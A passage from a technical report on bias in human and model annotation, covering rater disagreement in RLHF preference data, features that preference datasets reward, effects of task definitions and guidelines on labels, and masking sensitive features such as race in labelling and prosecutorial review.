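Raters in HH-RLHF received different instructions, but raters may also understand the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In this report's terms, that is definitional subjectivity, but they describe it using measurement invariance, a concept from psychological testing. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way for everyone who answers it. Without it, the average rating combines answers to different questions.

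Consistency checks cannot detect this problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will make the same choice when shown the same pair of answers a month later or in a different order, and so will pass every check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. The model that Sachdeva and colleagues applied to hate speech ratings is an example of the statistical approach.

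How a developer should respond to a disagreement depends on its cause. If raters understand "helpful" alike but want different things from a chatbot, a personalised reward model may be appropriate. If they understand the word differently, the developer should improve the question. It would be hard to distinguish these causes using preference labels alone, since both lead raters to consistently favour different answers.

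Ghafouri and colleagues ran experiments on a different problem, raters who contradict themselves. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

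Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction and doesn't just add symmetric noise. Their data fit that conclusion, but careless answering could produce the same pattern. If most prompts deserve a rating near 100, careless raters have much more room to err downwards than upwards, so their average will fall. The researchers acknowledge that whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model is an open question. The 18.6% does not measure how often raters understand a word differently, because a rater with an unusual but stable definition would have stayed in the data.

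### What seven datasets reward

To find out which features raters' choices favour, a researcher could list some likely ones, such as length and politeness, and test each. This would miss anything the researcher had not thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features automatically, in three steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data using a few active features at a time, then learns 32 features that capture how the answers differ. About four are active for a typical pair.
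2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and ask it to describe the difference in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that do not match the feature.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for the difference in length.

They applied it to seven datasets: Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between chatbots; Community Alignment and PRISM, which collected conversations about people's values; HH-RLHF; a set of Reddit posts; PKU-SafeRLHF; and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Some of the effects were large:

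| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
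| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

The features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model, so they capture about two thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. Raters' written explanations give some further support. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of them matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

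Labels in different datasets often favour opposite traits. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers commonly mix several datasets to train one model. The source of each label then becomes hidden context, meaning that it affects the label but is missing from the model's input. The conflicting preferences may cancel out or combine in unexpected ways.

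Movva and colleagues also estimated separate weights for individual raters in Community Alignment. Raters disagreed most about layout. On average they strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This is direct evidence of definitional subjectivity where the average preference is clearly not zero. Together, these produce bias if the developer wants layout to have no effect.

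The researchers note that these effects are correlations. The effect for sustainability is unlikely to reflect hostility to environmentalism, since three quarters of Community Alignment's raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read some of the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so the raters were probably penalising irrelevance. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who asked about it, even if the topic itself did not influence the raters.

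The developer has to judge whether a feature is unwanted, since the method cannot determine this. An Arena voter who dislikes refusals may be accurately reporting what a helpful chatbot would do for them. Movva and colleagues considered the preference unsafe because, where the feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other often complied.

To correct it, they reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The paper reports this gain of 37 percentage points as 37%. Performance on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

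A model that had learned nothing about safety would have scored about 25%. The original model scored 8.9%, so it had learned from the Arena labels to prefer unsafe answers. The corrected model still got more than half the questions wrong. The labels also affect how people compare finished chatbots. When the researchers recalculated Arena's ratings with the corrected labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 Elo points.

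### Tracing the bias to individual labels

Movva and colleagues start from a feature and find the labels that reflect it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead start from a small set of trusted comparisons and look for training labels that conflict with them. An influence function estimates how a model's error on the trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. If the error would increase, the label is suspect. Calculating this exactly for a large language model would take too much computation, so the researchers used a fast approximation.

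They planted biases in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, reversing 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one version and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. The trusted sets contained comparisons in which the better answer was concise, or helpful without being sycophantic. The method detected the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, while other methods that score each label for signs of error reached about 0.6.

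Real labels are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which are wrong. Min and colleagues took the 100 original labels that conflicted most with the concise set and asked people to review them, along with 100 chosen at random:

| Labels reviewed | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The labels flagged by the method were wrong more than three times as often as randomly chosen labels. But 38 of the 100 flagged labels were correct, so a developer who reversed them all automatically would introduce 38 new errors. The method is better suited to choosing which labels to review by hand or consider reweighting.

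The trusted set, like a set of gold labels, has to follow the developer's definition, but about 50 comparisons can be enough. The set must also resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used comparisons from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated two raters who perceived the same qualities in every answer but weighted them differently. Alice, the expert, gave correctness a weight of 1.04 and verbosity −0.33, and Bob started with other weights. The researchers examined which of Bob's labels helped or harmed predictions of Alice's choices, then used this to adjust his weights, which raised his agreement with her by 15.8%. The setup is close to the model of definitional subjectivity that Narimanzadeh and colleagues use, and the result suggests that a small expert sample can help correct a rater's definition. Real raters would be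 harder to correct, because they may also perceive the answers differently and may not be able to change their weights on request.

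## How far does a careful task definition help?

A definition gives the researcher some control over which features raters count. In the weighted-sum model, raters' average weight on a feature determines the bias, and raters agree more often when their weights vary less. A definition can change the average, reduce the variation, or do both.

### Three meanings of "linguistic bias"

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues measured how definitions affect ratings of news articles. An earlier review of 115 datasets, also led by Wessel, found that most relied on varying and often unstated definitions of bias.

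The experiment covered linguistic, gender, political and context bias. (Context bias concerns the information an article includes or leaves out.) For each category, the researchers wrote three definitions with different targets. These were the targets for linguistic bias, with the average rating that articles received under each:

| What the definition targets | Example of biased wording | Average rating (1 to 6) |
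|---|---|---|
| Loaded word choice | Police "crushed a mob" instead of "dispersed the crowd" | 3.77 |
| Grammar that hides who acted | "Disability benefits were cut by 8%", with no mention of the minister | 3.40 |
| Demeaning labels | "Junkies" instead of "people with opioid addiction" | 2.97 |

Each definition came in a short version with one example and a long version with more explanation and three examples. Each of 354 Americans read six articles from a pool of 300 and rated how strongly they agreed that each article contained each category of bias. For each category, a participant saw one of the six definitions, chosen at random.

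Changing the target of the definition moved the average rating for linguistic bias by 0.80 points according to the averages above, or 0.84 in the paper's table of differences. The largest shift was about a third of a point for gender bias and about a fifth for political and context bias. These shifts are small compared with the variation between individual ratings. The choice of target accounted for 4.4% of the variation in linguistic ratings and about 1% or less in the other categories. But adding more raters does not average the shift out. If a developer called an article biased when its average rating was above 3.5, the typical article would be biased under the definition about word choice and unbiased under the other two.

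The longer versions had much less effect. They raised the average for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 and made no detectable difference in the other three categories.

Raters who had received the same definition still disagreed. Two to four people rated each of about 15% of the combinations of article and definition, and two people rating the same combination differed by 1.36 points on average. Krippendorff's *α* (alpha), an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.39 overall. It was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.18 for context, 0.17 for linguistic and 0.11 for gender bias. The overall figure probably overstates agreement because it pools categories with very different averages, so people who agreed only that gender bias was rarer than context bias would still score above zero.

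A definition can change what raters measure without making them agree. Political bias had the highest agreement and the smallest shift, perhaps because most people already understood it similarly and the definitions had little to change.

The low agreement is weaker evidence against careful definitions than it may seem, because the statement that participants rated began with "In my opinion", which encourages personal judgments. Participants could reopen the panel containing the definition while rating, and did so for about 21% of the linguistic ratings but only 6.5% of the political ones.

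Wessel and colleagues also found that in three of the four categories, the definition mattered most for articles with middling ratings. This may be partly arithmetic, since an article can average close to 1 only if nearly everyone rates it 1 under every definition. Still, a developer has to worry most about these articles, because a small shift in rating can move them across a threshold.

### Guidelines that settle cases

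Some guidelines make raters agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches to labelling. In a descriptive project, raters give their own views, and the labels serve as a detailed survey. In a prescriptive project, raters apply one view that the researcher has written down. A sociologist studying beliefs about hate speech would choose the descriptive approach, and an engineer who has to enforce a site's policy would choose the prescriptive one.

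An unwanted feature is mainly a problem for prescriptive projects, because in a descriptive project whatever raters count is part of the finding. Röttger and colleagues complain that many datasets are neither clearly prescriptive nor clearly descriptive. Raters for one dataset received 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, and the raters had to decide which hashtags were problematic.

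To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly assigned 60 British workers on Mechanical Turk to three groups, who labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Three earlier raters had split two to one on each tweet.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
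| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The control group received a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. Its raters agreed with each other no more than people who had simply reported their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Raters given the short definition apparently still applied their own.

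The detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement, while the longer definitions of media bias hardly did, raising *α* from 0.35 to 0.40. This is probably because they added different kinds of detail. Wessel and colleagues' longer definitions explained the same target with more examples. They deliberately left out edge cases and counterexamples, because those could change how people understood the definition. Guidelines for a prescriptive project are supposed to rule on such cases. A ruling like "swearing at a plan does not count" changes the construct, and it is the kind of detail that could lower a weight.

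The experiment by Röttger and colleagues provides strong evidence about agreement but only weak evidence about bias, because it compared raters with one another and did not check their labels against an expert's reading of the guidelines.

Raters in the prescriptive group received guidelines and were also asked to "disregard any feelings" about whether they personally found a post hateful. The control group's prompt, as the paper prints it, had no such request, so the improvement could have come from the guidelines, the request or both. The guidelines are the more plausible cause because they specified what to do with particular kinds of post.

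Detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write. Facebook's guidelines for moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Any guideline also has gaps that raters must fill with judgement, and Röttger and colleagues accept that implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit. They therefore recommend a diverse group of raters for prescriptive projects too.

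*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they relied on for each label, so that researchers can see how they are using the guidelines. Most projects don't record this. If raters cited the rule about insults for comments that contained only swearing, the researcher could spot the mistake and clarify the rule. The record is less helpful for detecting the effect of the profile picture, because a rater whose impression of a comment depends partly on its author's apparent race can still sincerely cite the rule about insults.

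### Definitions that let raters' politics in

The wording of a task also affects how much the labels depend on who does the rating. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, studied this for argument mining, in which a program finds the sentences in a text that make an argument. They took 300 sentences about cloning and 300 about the minimum wage, and adapted guidelines from four earlier projects. They recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups of nearly equal size: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person labelled about ten sentences using one guideline, and every sentence received one label from each group under each guideline.

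The researchers also trained BERT, a language model, on each group's labels for one topic and tested it on each group's labels for the other topic. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of arguments a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Guideline | What counts | Significant gap between liberals and conservatives | F1 of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
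| 1 | An opinionated claim, whatever its relation to the topic | No | 0.63 to 0.72 |
| 2 | A statement that clearly supports or contests something about the topic | Yes | 0.36 to 0.79 |
| 3 | The same, backed by evidence or reasoning | Yes | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or contests something about the topic | Yes | 0.41 to 0.55 |

Under guidelines 2, 3 and 4, conservatives marked more sentences as arguments than liberals did, and men marked more than women. Conservative men differed most from the other groups. Under guideline 1, neither gender nor politics made a significant difference.

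Whose labels a model learned from mattered most under guideline 2. Models trained on conservative women's labels had F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.39, whichever group supplied the test labels. Models trained on conservative men's labels scored between 0.72 and 0.79. Part of this gap probably reflects how readily each group labelled sentences as arguments, since when arguments are common, F1 tends to be higher for a model that marks many sentences. Each model also had only 300 training sentences. Even so, under guideline 1 it hardly mattered whose labels a model learned from.

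Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues accept that the difficulty of the guidelines may explain how often raters said yes, but they attribute the differences in agreement and in the models' performance to the social characteristics of the groups. The table suggests another possible explanation for the political gaps. Guideline 1 is the only one that does not ask raters to consider whether a sentence supports or contests something, so it gives them less reason to think about their own position on the minimum wage. If this explanation is right, a researcher may be able to reduce an unwanted weight by removing the question that prompts it, without mentioning the feature. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the guidelines differed in many other ways.

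Guideline 1 also produced low agreement, although the groups marked similar shares of sentences. Guideline 3 had the most consistent agreement across pairs of groups but also the clearest political gap. A researcher who chose between the two by agreement scores might well have picked the one whose labels were more influenced by politics.

With roughly 1,200 labels from each political side, the study could easily have missed a gap of less than four percentage points under guideline 1. The significance tests also treated all labels as independent, although each person supplied about ten. If labels from the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, they would contain only about half as much information as independent labels. The political gap under guideline 3 (*p* ≤ 0.0001) is more likely to remain significant after correcting for this than the one under guideline 2 (*p* ≤ 0.01).

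*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) similarly suggests that platforms labelling political content may need to take a definite position on how the labelling screen states their policy, but that the effect of doing so may depend on the raters' own politics.

The media bias experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this. Raters' political orientation had almost no effect on their ratings, but Wessel and colleagues measured whether liberals or conservatives gave higher ratings overall, across articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A conservative who rated left-leaning articles too harshly and right-leaning ones too leniently could still have an ordinary average.

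### Asking raters to set their opinions aside

In an experiment published in 2019, Hube and colleagues tested whether raters judge a statement differently when they agree with it. As they had expected, people more often called a statement neutral when it matched their own position.

*Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) adds that the biased labels came from workers with strong opinions, and describes the proposed remedy as promising. The remedy estimates each worker's bias from their labels and their stated opinion on the topic. Workers therefore don't have to notice their own bias, but the remedy is limited to features that the researcher has thought of and that raters will report honestly. Most people will say what they think of abortion law, but fewer would admit that an author's apparent race affects them.

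None of these experiments isolates the effect of a plain instruction to ignore a named feature. In the closest test on human raters, information about a tweet's dialect made them less likely to call it offensive, but the raters were also advised how to use that information. To measure the effect of the instruction alone, a researcher would have to keep the definition and the items the same and vary only the sentence that excludes the feature.

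### Splitting toxicity into narrower questions

A researcher can ask raters to judge specific criteria instead of asking for an overall verdict that leaves something out. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, note that some messages in one well-known hate speech dataset would not qualify as hate speech under the definitions used for two others. They cite earlier work that recommends objective criteria and fine-grained classes. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) similarly breaks hate speech into numbered criteria, and suggests using only some of them when the aim is to collect raters' own beliefs.

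Suppose the site with the budget comment wants to flag personal attacks, threats and attacks on groups, but wants to ignore swearing. Instead of asking "Is this comment toxic?", it could ask four questions:

| Question | Answer for the budget comment | Counts towards the label |
|---|---|---|
| Does the comment insult a person or group, beyond criticising what they did? | No, it criticises a vote | Yes |
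| Does it threaten anyone, or encourage others to harm them? | No | Yes |
| Does it demean people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain swearing, and if so, what is the swearing aimed at? | Yes, at the plan | No |

A comment is toxic if the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, so the budget comment is not toxic. The question about swearing has no effect on the label, but it gives raters somewhere to record the "damn". It also lets the researcher check whether raters see more insults in comments that contain swearing, although real insults often include it too.

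In the model's terms, raters now supply the features *X*, and the researcher supplies the weights *ω*. This should help if people agree more about which features they see than about how to weight them, as the human raters did in the small study by Cao and colleagues.

Splitting a question into narrower ones cannot remove bias that affects the narrower answers. Raters must still judge whether a remark is an insult. If the profile picture leads some of them to read "whoever voted for it should resign" as an insult, their bias moves from the overall verdict to the answer about insults.

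It can also add random error. Suppose a rater wrongly answers yes to each of the three questions that count for 5% of harmless comments, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one wrong yes is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

Using several raters helps, but the order of the steps matters. If the researcher works out a verdict for each of three raters and then takes the majority, about 5.5% of harmless comments are still labelled toxic. Taking the majority on each question first and then applying the rule lowers this to about 2.2%. The second order handles random error better, but it can miss comments that most raters consider toxic. If one rater says a comment is an insult, another says it demeans a group, and a third objects to nothing, two of the three consider it toxic, but no question has a majority.

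A label produced by applying a rule to raters' answers to factual questions can differ from their direct verdict, even when nobody makes a mistake. Most people would agree that the comment "Only an idiot would cut the bus budget" contains an insult, so the rule flags it. If the site asked the same people whether the comment broke its rules on toxicity, some would say no because the insult is mild. Their verdict depends on severity, which the factual questions don't measure. A site that wants to reproduce such verdicts has to collect them, or ask how severe each insult is and choose a cut-off.

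### Agreement at the expense of meaning

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, warn against defining a vague concept too exhaustively. They repeat a story from 1999 about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get high agreement between raters and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

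Kraus and Kroll argue that no labelling scheme can fully define a subjective concept without departing from how people use it. For tasks such as identifying sexist or political language, they recommend relying on raters' everyday understanding and treating their disagreements as information.

The force of this objection depends on what the labels are meant to measure. It is decisive if the researchers wanted to know what viewers regard as violent, because a precise rule that viewers reject measures something else. It matters much less to an engineer who must apply a published policy (whether that policy is legitimate is a separate dispute). The problem in the story may also lie more in the scheme's weights than in its precision. If raters accurately counted people getting hurt, the mistake was to weight a fall from a trampoline like a shooting. Better weights would have avoided the odd result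 without making raters rely on intuition.

Splitting toxicity into questions does carry the risk that the objection describes. Each question makes the labels more consistent, but the researcher cannot tell from the answers when the rule that combines them no longer matches the construct. One safeguard is to read a sample of the comments that the rule flags and check whether the site wants to remove them.

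### Do language models follow the definition?

A language model could respond to a definition in two ways. It might apply the definition as written, or it might fall back on the everyday meaning of the label, which it has absorbed from its training text. Wessel and colleagues gave four models the same articles and definitions as the human participants. Each model rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions. The table lists the largest shift in the average rating between any two targets:

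| Raters | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Changing the definition shifted the models' ratings more than people's in every case except one. The exception was Llama, which found almost no gender bias under any definition, with averages between 1.04 and 1.10, so its ratings had little room to differ.

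The researchers suggest that people bring a general idea of "bias" to the task, and that any one definition partly brings the rest of that idea to mind. A rater whose definition mentions only grammar may still mark an article down for calling people "junkies". The researchers suggest that models lack this general idea and stay closer to the wording. If so, it may be easier to get a model to ignore a feature than to get a person to ignore it.

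The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Nobody established how much bias of each kind the articles contained, so a larger shift could mean either that a model followed the definition more closely or that it overreacted. Some of the models' reactions also had little to do with meaning. Lengthening the definition of context bias without changing its target raised Qwen's ratings and lowered Llama's. A rater who followed only the definition's meaning would have given much the same ratings for both versions.

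Other evidence suggests that a word's everyday meaning persists even when the task defines it differently. When Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra their raters' definition of sexism, the model still flagged too many comments that merely discussed gender. The problem is not confined to older or weaker systems, since GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer than GPT-4o (released in 2024) and the two small open models in the media bias experiment.

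A model's reported confidence does not help reveal the effect, since it stayed nearly constant in the media bias experiment while the ratings changed. Checking one model against another can also mislead. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but model ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.26 to 0.51. Disagreement among the human raters explains part of that difference, since each article had only about seven of them. Even so, two models that agree closely may both apply the definition in a way that few people would recognise.

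A definition also has to make clear how to label the cases that raters will meet. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* has a good example, a rubric for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. Specifying the tutorial and saying that the student will read "all the materials" raises the score to 1, and naming the five assigned articles raises it to 2. Four raters with PhD-level expertise reached agreement above 0.85 in a pilot, and a language model is expected to do about as well, according to the guide. Raters can judge a goal's specificity from its wording, which is seldom true of toxicity. Models do not resolve ambiguity in a construct and sometimes amplify it, according to the same guide.

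Models make it easy to try several definitions. Wessel and colleagues recommend labelling the same items under at least two definitions with different targets and reporting how much the results vary. To check whether a model ignores an unwanted feature such as swearing, a researcher could have it score the same comments with and without the sentence that excludes swearing. If the model follows the instruction, adding the sentence should lower the scores of comments that contain swearing and leave the other scores unchanged.

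## Does hiding the unwanted feature work?

Instead of asking raters to ignore a feature, a researcher can mask it. "Masking" can mean hiding the feature from raters before they label, for example by showing them the budget comment without its author's profile picture. It can also mean letting raters see the picture and deleting it from the model's training data after they label.

Hiding the picture from raters can prevent the bias, because they cannot give weight to something they neither see nor guess. Deleting it only from the model's input comes too late, because the picture has already biased the labels. The model will reproduce as much of that bias as its other inputs allow.

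### Deleting the feature from the model's input

Suppose the picture adds 0.2 to the average toxicity score of the comments that have it. It accompanies 80% of comments written in a particular dialect and 10% of other comments. If comments are otherwise alike, those in the dialect will score 0.16 too high on average (80% of 0.2) and the others 0.02 too high. A model that has no access to the picture will therefore give the dialect a coefficient of:

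0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14

So 70% of the effect returns through the proxy, even if no rater gave the dialect any weight. The model also spreads the shift differently from the raters:

| Comment | Shift in raters' scores | Shift in the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and dialect | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Picture only | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Dialect only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.02 |

If half of all comments are in the dialect, the average gap between authors with and without the picture falls from 0.2 to about 0.1. Deleting the picture helps the authors who had it, but moves part of their penalty to people with the same dialect whom the raters had treated fairly.

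The more proxies remain in the data, the more of a hidden feature's effect can return. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could infer race from police files after removing the race field. The model had an AUC of 0.92 for predicting whether a case involved a Black suspect, where 0.5 is guessing. It still had the location, an estimate of race based on names, and the officer's full narrative, which could mention race. A model given only the alleged offence reached 0.63.

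It can be better to keep the picture in the training data and then give every comment the same value for it when the model makes predictions. In the example, a model trained with the picture will attribute the 0.2 difference to it and none to the dialect, so holding the picture's value constant removes the difference. This works only if comments with and without the picture are equally toxic when their other features are the same. Otherwise, some of the 0.2 reflects real toxicity, and the developer cannot tell how much from the labels alone.

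### Hiding the feature from raters

Narimanzadeh and colleagues used random profile pictures in their Twitter experiment to protect the posters' privacy, but they did not test whether this changed the labels.

Raters may still react to a random picture, which a blank space would avoid. Suppose a certain picture raises raters' scores by 0.2 on average, and software randomly shows it beside half the comments, with a new draw for each rater. Every comment then scores 0.1 too high on average, whoever wrote it. The bias no longer falls on one group, but it would be enough to lift the budget comment from 0.9 to its threshold of 1.0.

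Raters can also guess a hidden feature from other cues, and the better they guess, the less hiding it helps. If they see a dialect but no picture, they may guess what the author looks like and react to the guess. Suppose each rating shifts by 0.2 times the probability the rater assigns to the author belonging to a group, and raters put this probability at 50% for actual members and 30% for everyone else. The remaining gap is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04, a fifth of the 0.2 gap there would be if a picture showed them who belonged to the group.

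### Race-blind review of criminal cases

Prosecutors who decide whether to charge a suspect do something similar to labelling. They read a written report and choose between a few answers, and the suspect's race should not influence the choice. In 2019 and 2020, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues piloted redaction software in the district attorney's office of a large American county. The software replaced mentions of race, names, locations, and descriptions such as hair and eye colour in police narratives with neutral placeholders, so that a prosecutor could still follow who did what. In 30 narratives that a person had also redacted, the software caught 97% of what it should have removed, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

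One member of the research team, who knew the county's reports, then tried to guess from the redacted versions which cases involved a Black suspect. The guesses had an AUC of 0.65 when this person judged cases one at a time and 0.70 when choosing between two. Neither was significantly better than the 0.63 of the model given only the alleged offence, which a prosecutor has to see. However, a model given the redacted reports reached 0.75, so some clues remained, and an experienced prosecutor might notice more of them than one researcher did.

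Prosecutors completed over 400 race-blind reviews. They eventually charged 57% of those cases, compared with 52% of cases without a blind review. For Black suspects, the rates were 52% with a blind review and 56% without; for Hispanic suspects, they were 68% and 51%. The difference for Hispanic suspects is large, but supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review, so the two sets of cases were not fully comparable. After adjusting for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other factors, the researchers found no significant effect of blinding, although the estimates were imprecise.

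This is weak evidence against blinding. The office's decisions over the previous six years had shown little sign of racial bias, so there may have been almost none to remove. *Race and Class*, by Robertson, Baughman and Wright, had also randomly varied the suspect's race in written case descriptions and found no evidence that it affected prosecutors' charging decisions. The pilot's final decisions were also not blind, because prosecutors recorded a preliminary decision on the redacted report, then saw the complete file and had to explain any change.

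Prosecutors changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases after seeing the complete file, more often towards leniency, so the share they wanted to charge fell from 68% to 57%. Race may not be the reason, because the complete file also included photographs, video and later reports. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have been harsher when personal details were removed, or may have chosen "charge" when unsure. Blinding could likewise make raters stricter with everyone while making their treatment of groups more equal.

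California has since made race-blind review compulsory. Its rules require prosecutors' offices to remove names, mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour before the first charging decision. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, examined whether this is enough. They had a language model rate the clues to race in 1,445 police reports from across the country, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-White. To represent redaction, they left out the clues that it would remove:

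| Information available | AUC within a county |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.82 |
| After the redaction California requires | 0.70 |
| After also removing locations, hairstyle and eye colour | 0.63 |
| County, alleged offence and basic structure of the report only | 0.53 |

The required redaction removed less than half of the signal above the last row. Removing the extra details eliminated 43.1% of what was left. These figures apply only when redaction succeeds. In a separate sample of longer reports, the researchers' software left at least one legally prohibited detail in 3.3% of narratives. People may guess better or worse than the model did.

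Walia and colleagues also warn that if most suspects in a county come from one group, prosecutors may assume that every anonymous suspect does, and judge all of them more harshly. As with the random pictures, the bias then shifts all decisions by the same amount, so it no longer creates a difference between groups, but the decisions are still wrong.

A randomised trial should show more clearly whether blinding changes decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered one, also under the title *Blind Justice*, with about 49,000 planned cases at five sites. It was designed mainly to test whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and everyone else. They calculated that a trial of this size had an 81% chance of detecting the effect if blind review removed most of a 2.75-point gap. Walia and colleagues mentioned in September 2026 that a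 randomised trial of race-blind charging had recently ended, but gave no results.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues review the evidence from hiring, which is more favourable but mixed. Orchestras that held blind auditions became more likely to select women, and anonymous résumés can lead to more interviews for women and minorities. The benefit disappears at the interview, when employers learn who the candidates are. Blinding can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because an employer who would have made allowances for a gap in a minority candidate's record cannot do so without knowing the candidate is from a minority.

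### When the feature is part of the text

Dialect is harder to hide than a profile picture because it is part of the wording itself. If someone rewrote a comment in standard English before raters saw it, the raters would be labelling the rewriter's idea of what the author meant. Walia and colleagues face the same problem with quotations from victims who speak African American English. The quotations are clues to race, but the researchers think prosecutors should probably read them unaltered because the exact words are evidence.

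Masking identity terms can also hide information that raters need. Suppose a site replaces the name of every group with a placeholder, so that raters see only "These people are ruining the country." If the original was about bankers, it was a complaint about a profession, but if it was about Muslims, it was an attack on a religious group, which the site's definition of toxicity may well include. The researcher wants raters to ignore the word "Muslims" on its own but consider it when it is combined with an attack, and masking stops the word from influencing raters in either case.

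Developers face this problem with model inputs too. Garg and colleagues describe a method that replaces a sensitive word with a more general one, such as "black" with "color". In a case study, they found that this can shift the bias onto other words. They also describe a gentler approach, which keeps identity terms in the input but penalises the model for relying on them:

loss = error on the labels + *α* × (sum of squared importance scores of the identity terms)

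A larger *α* (alpha) makes the model rely less on the terms. In tests on two hate speech datasets, this reduced the number of harmless posts the model flagged. But a larger *α* also makes the model less able to use a term where it matters, and doesn't stop the model from relying on proxies.

### When raters need more context

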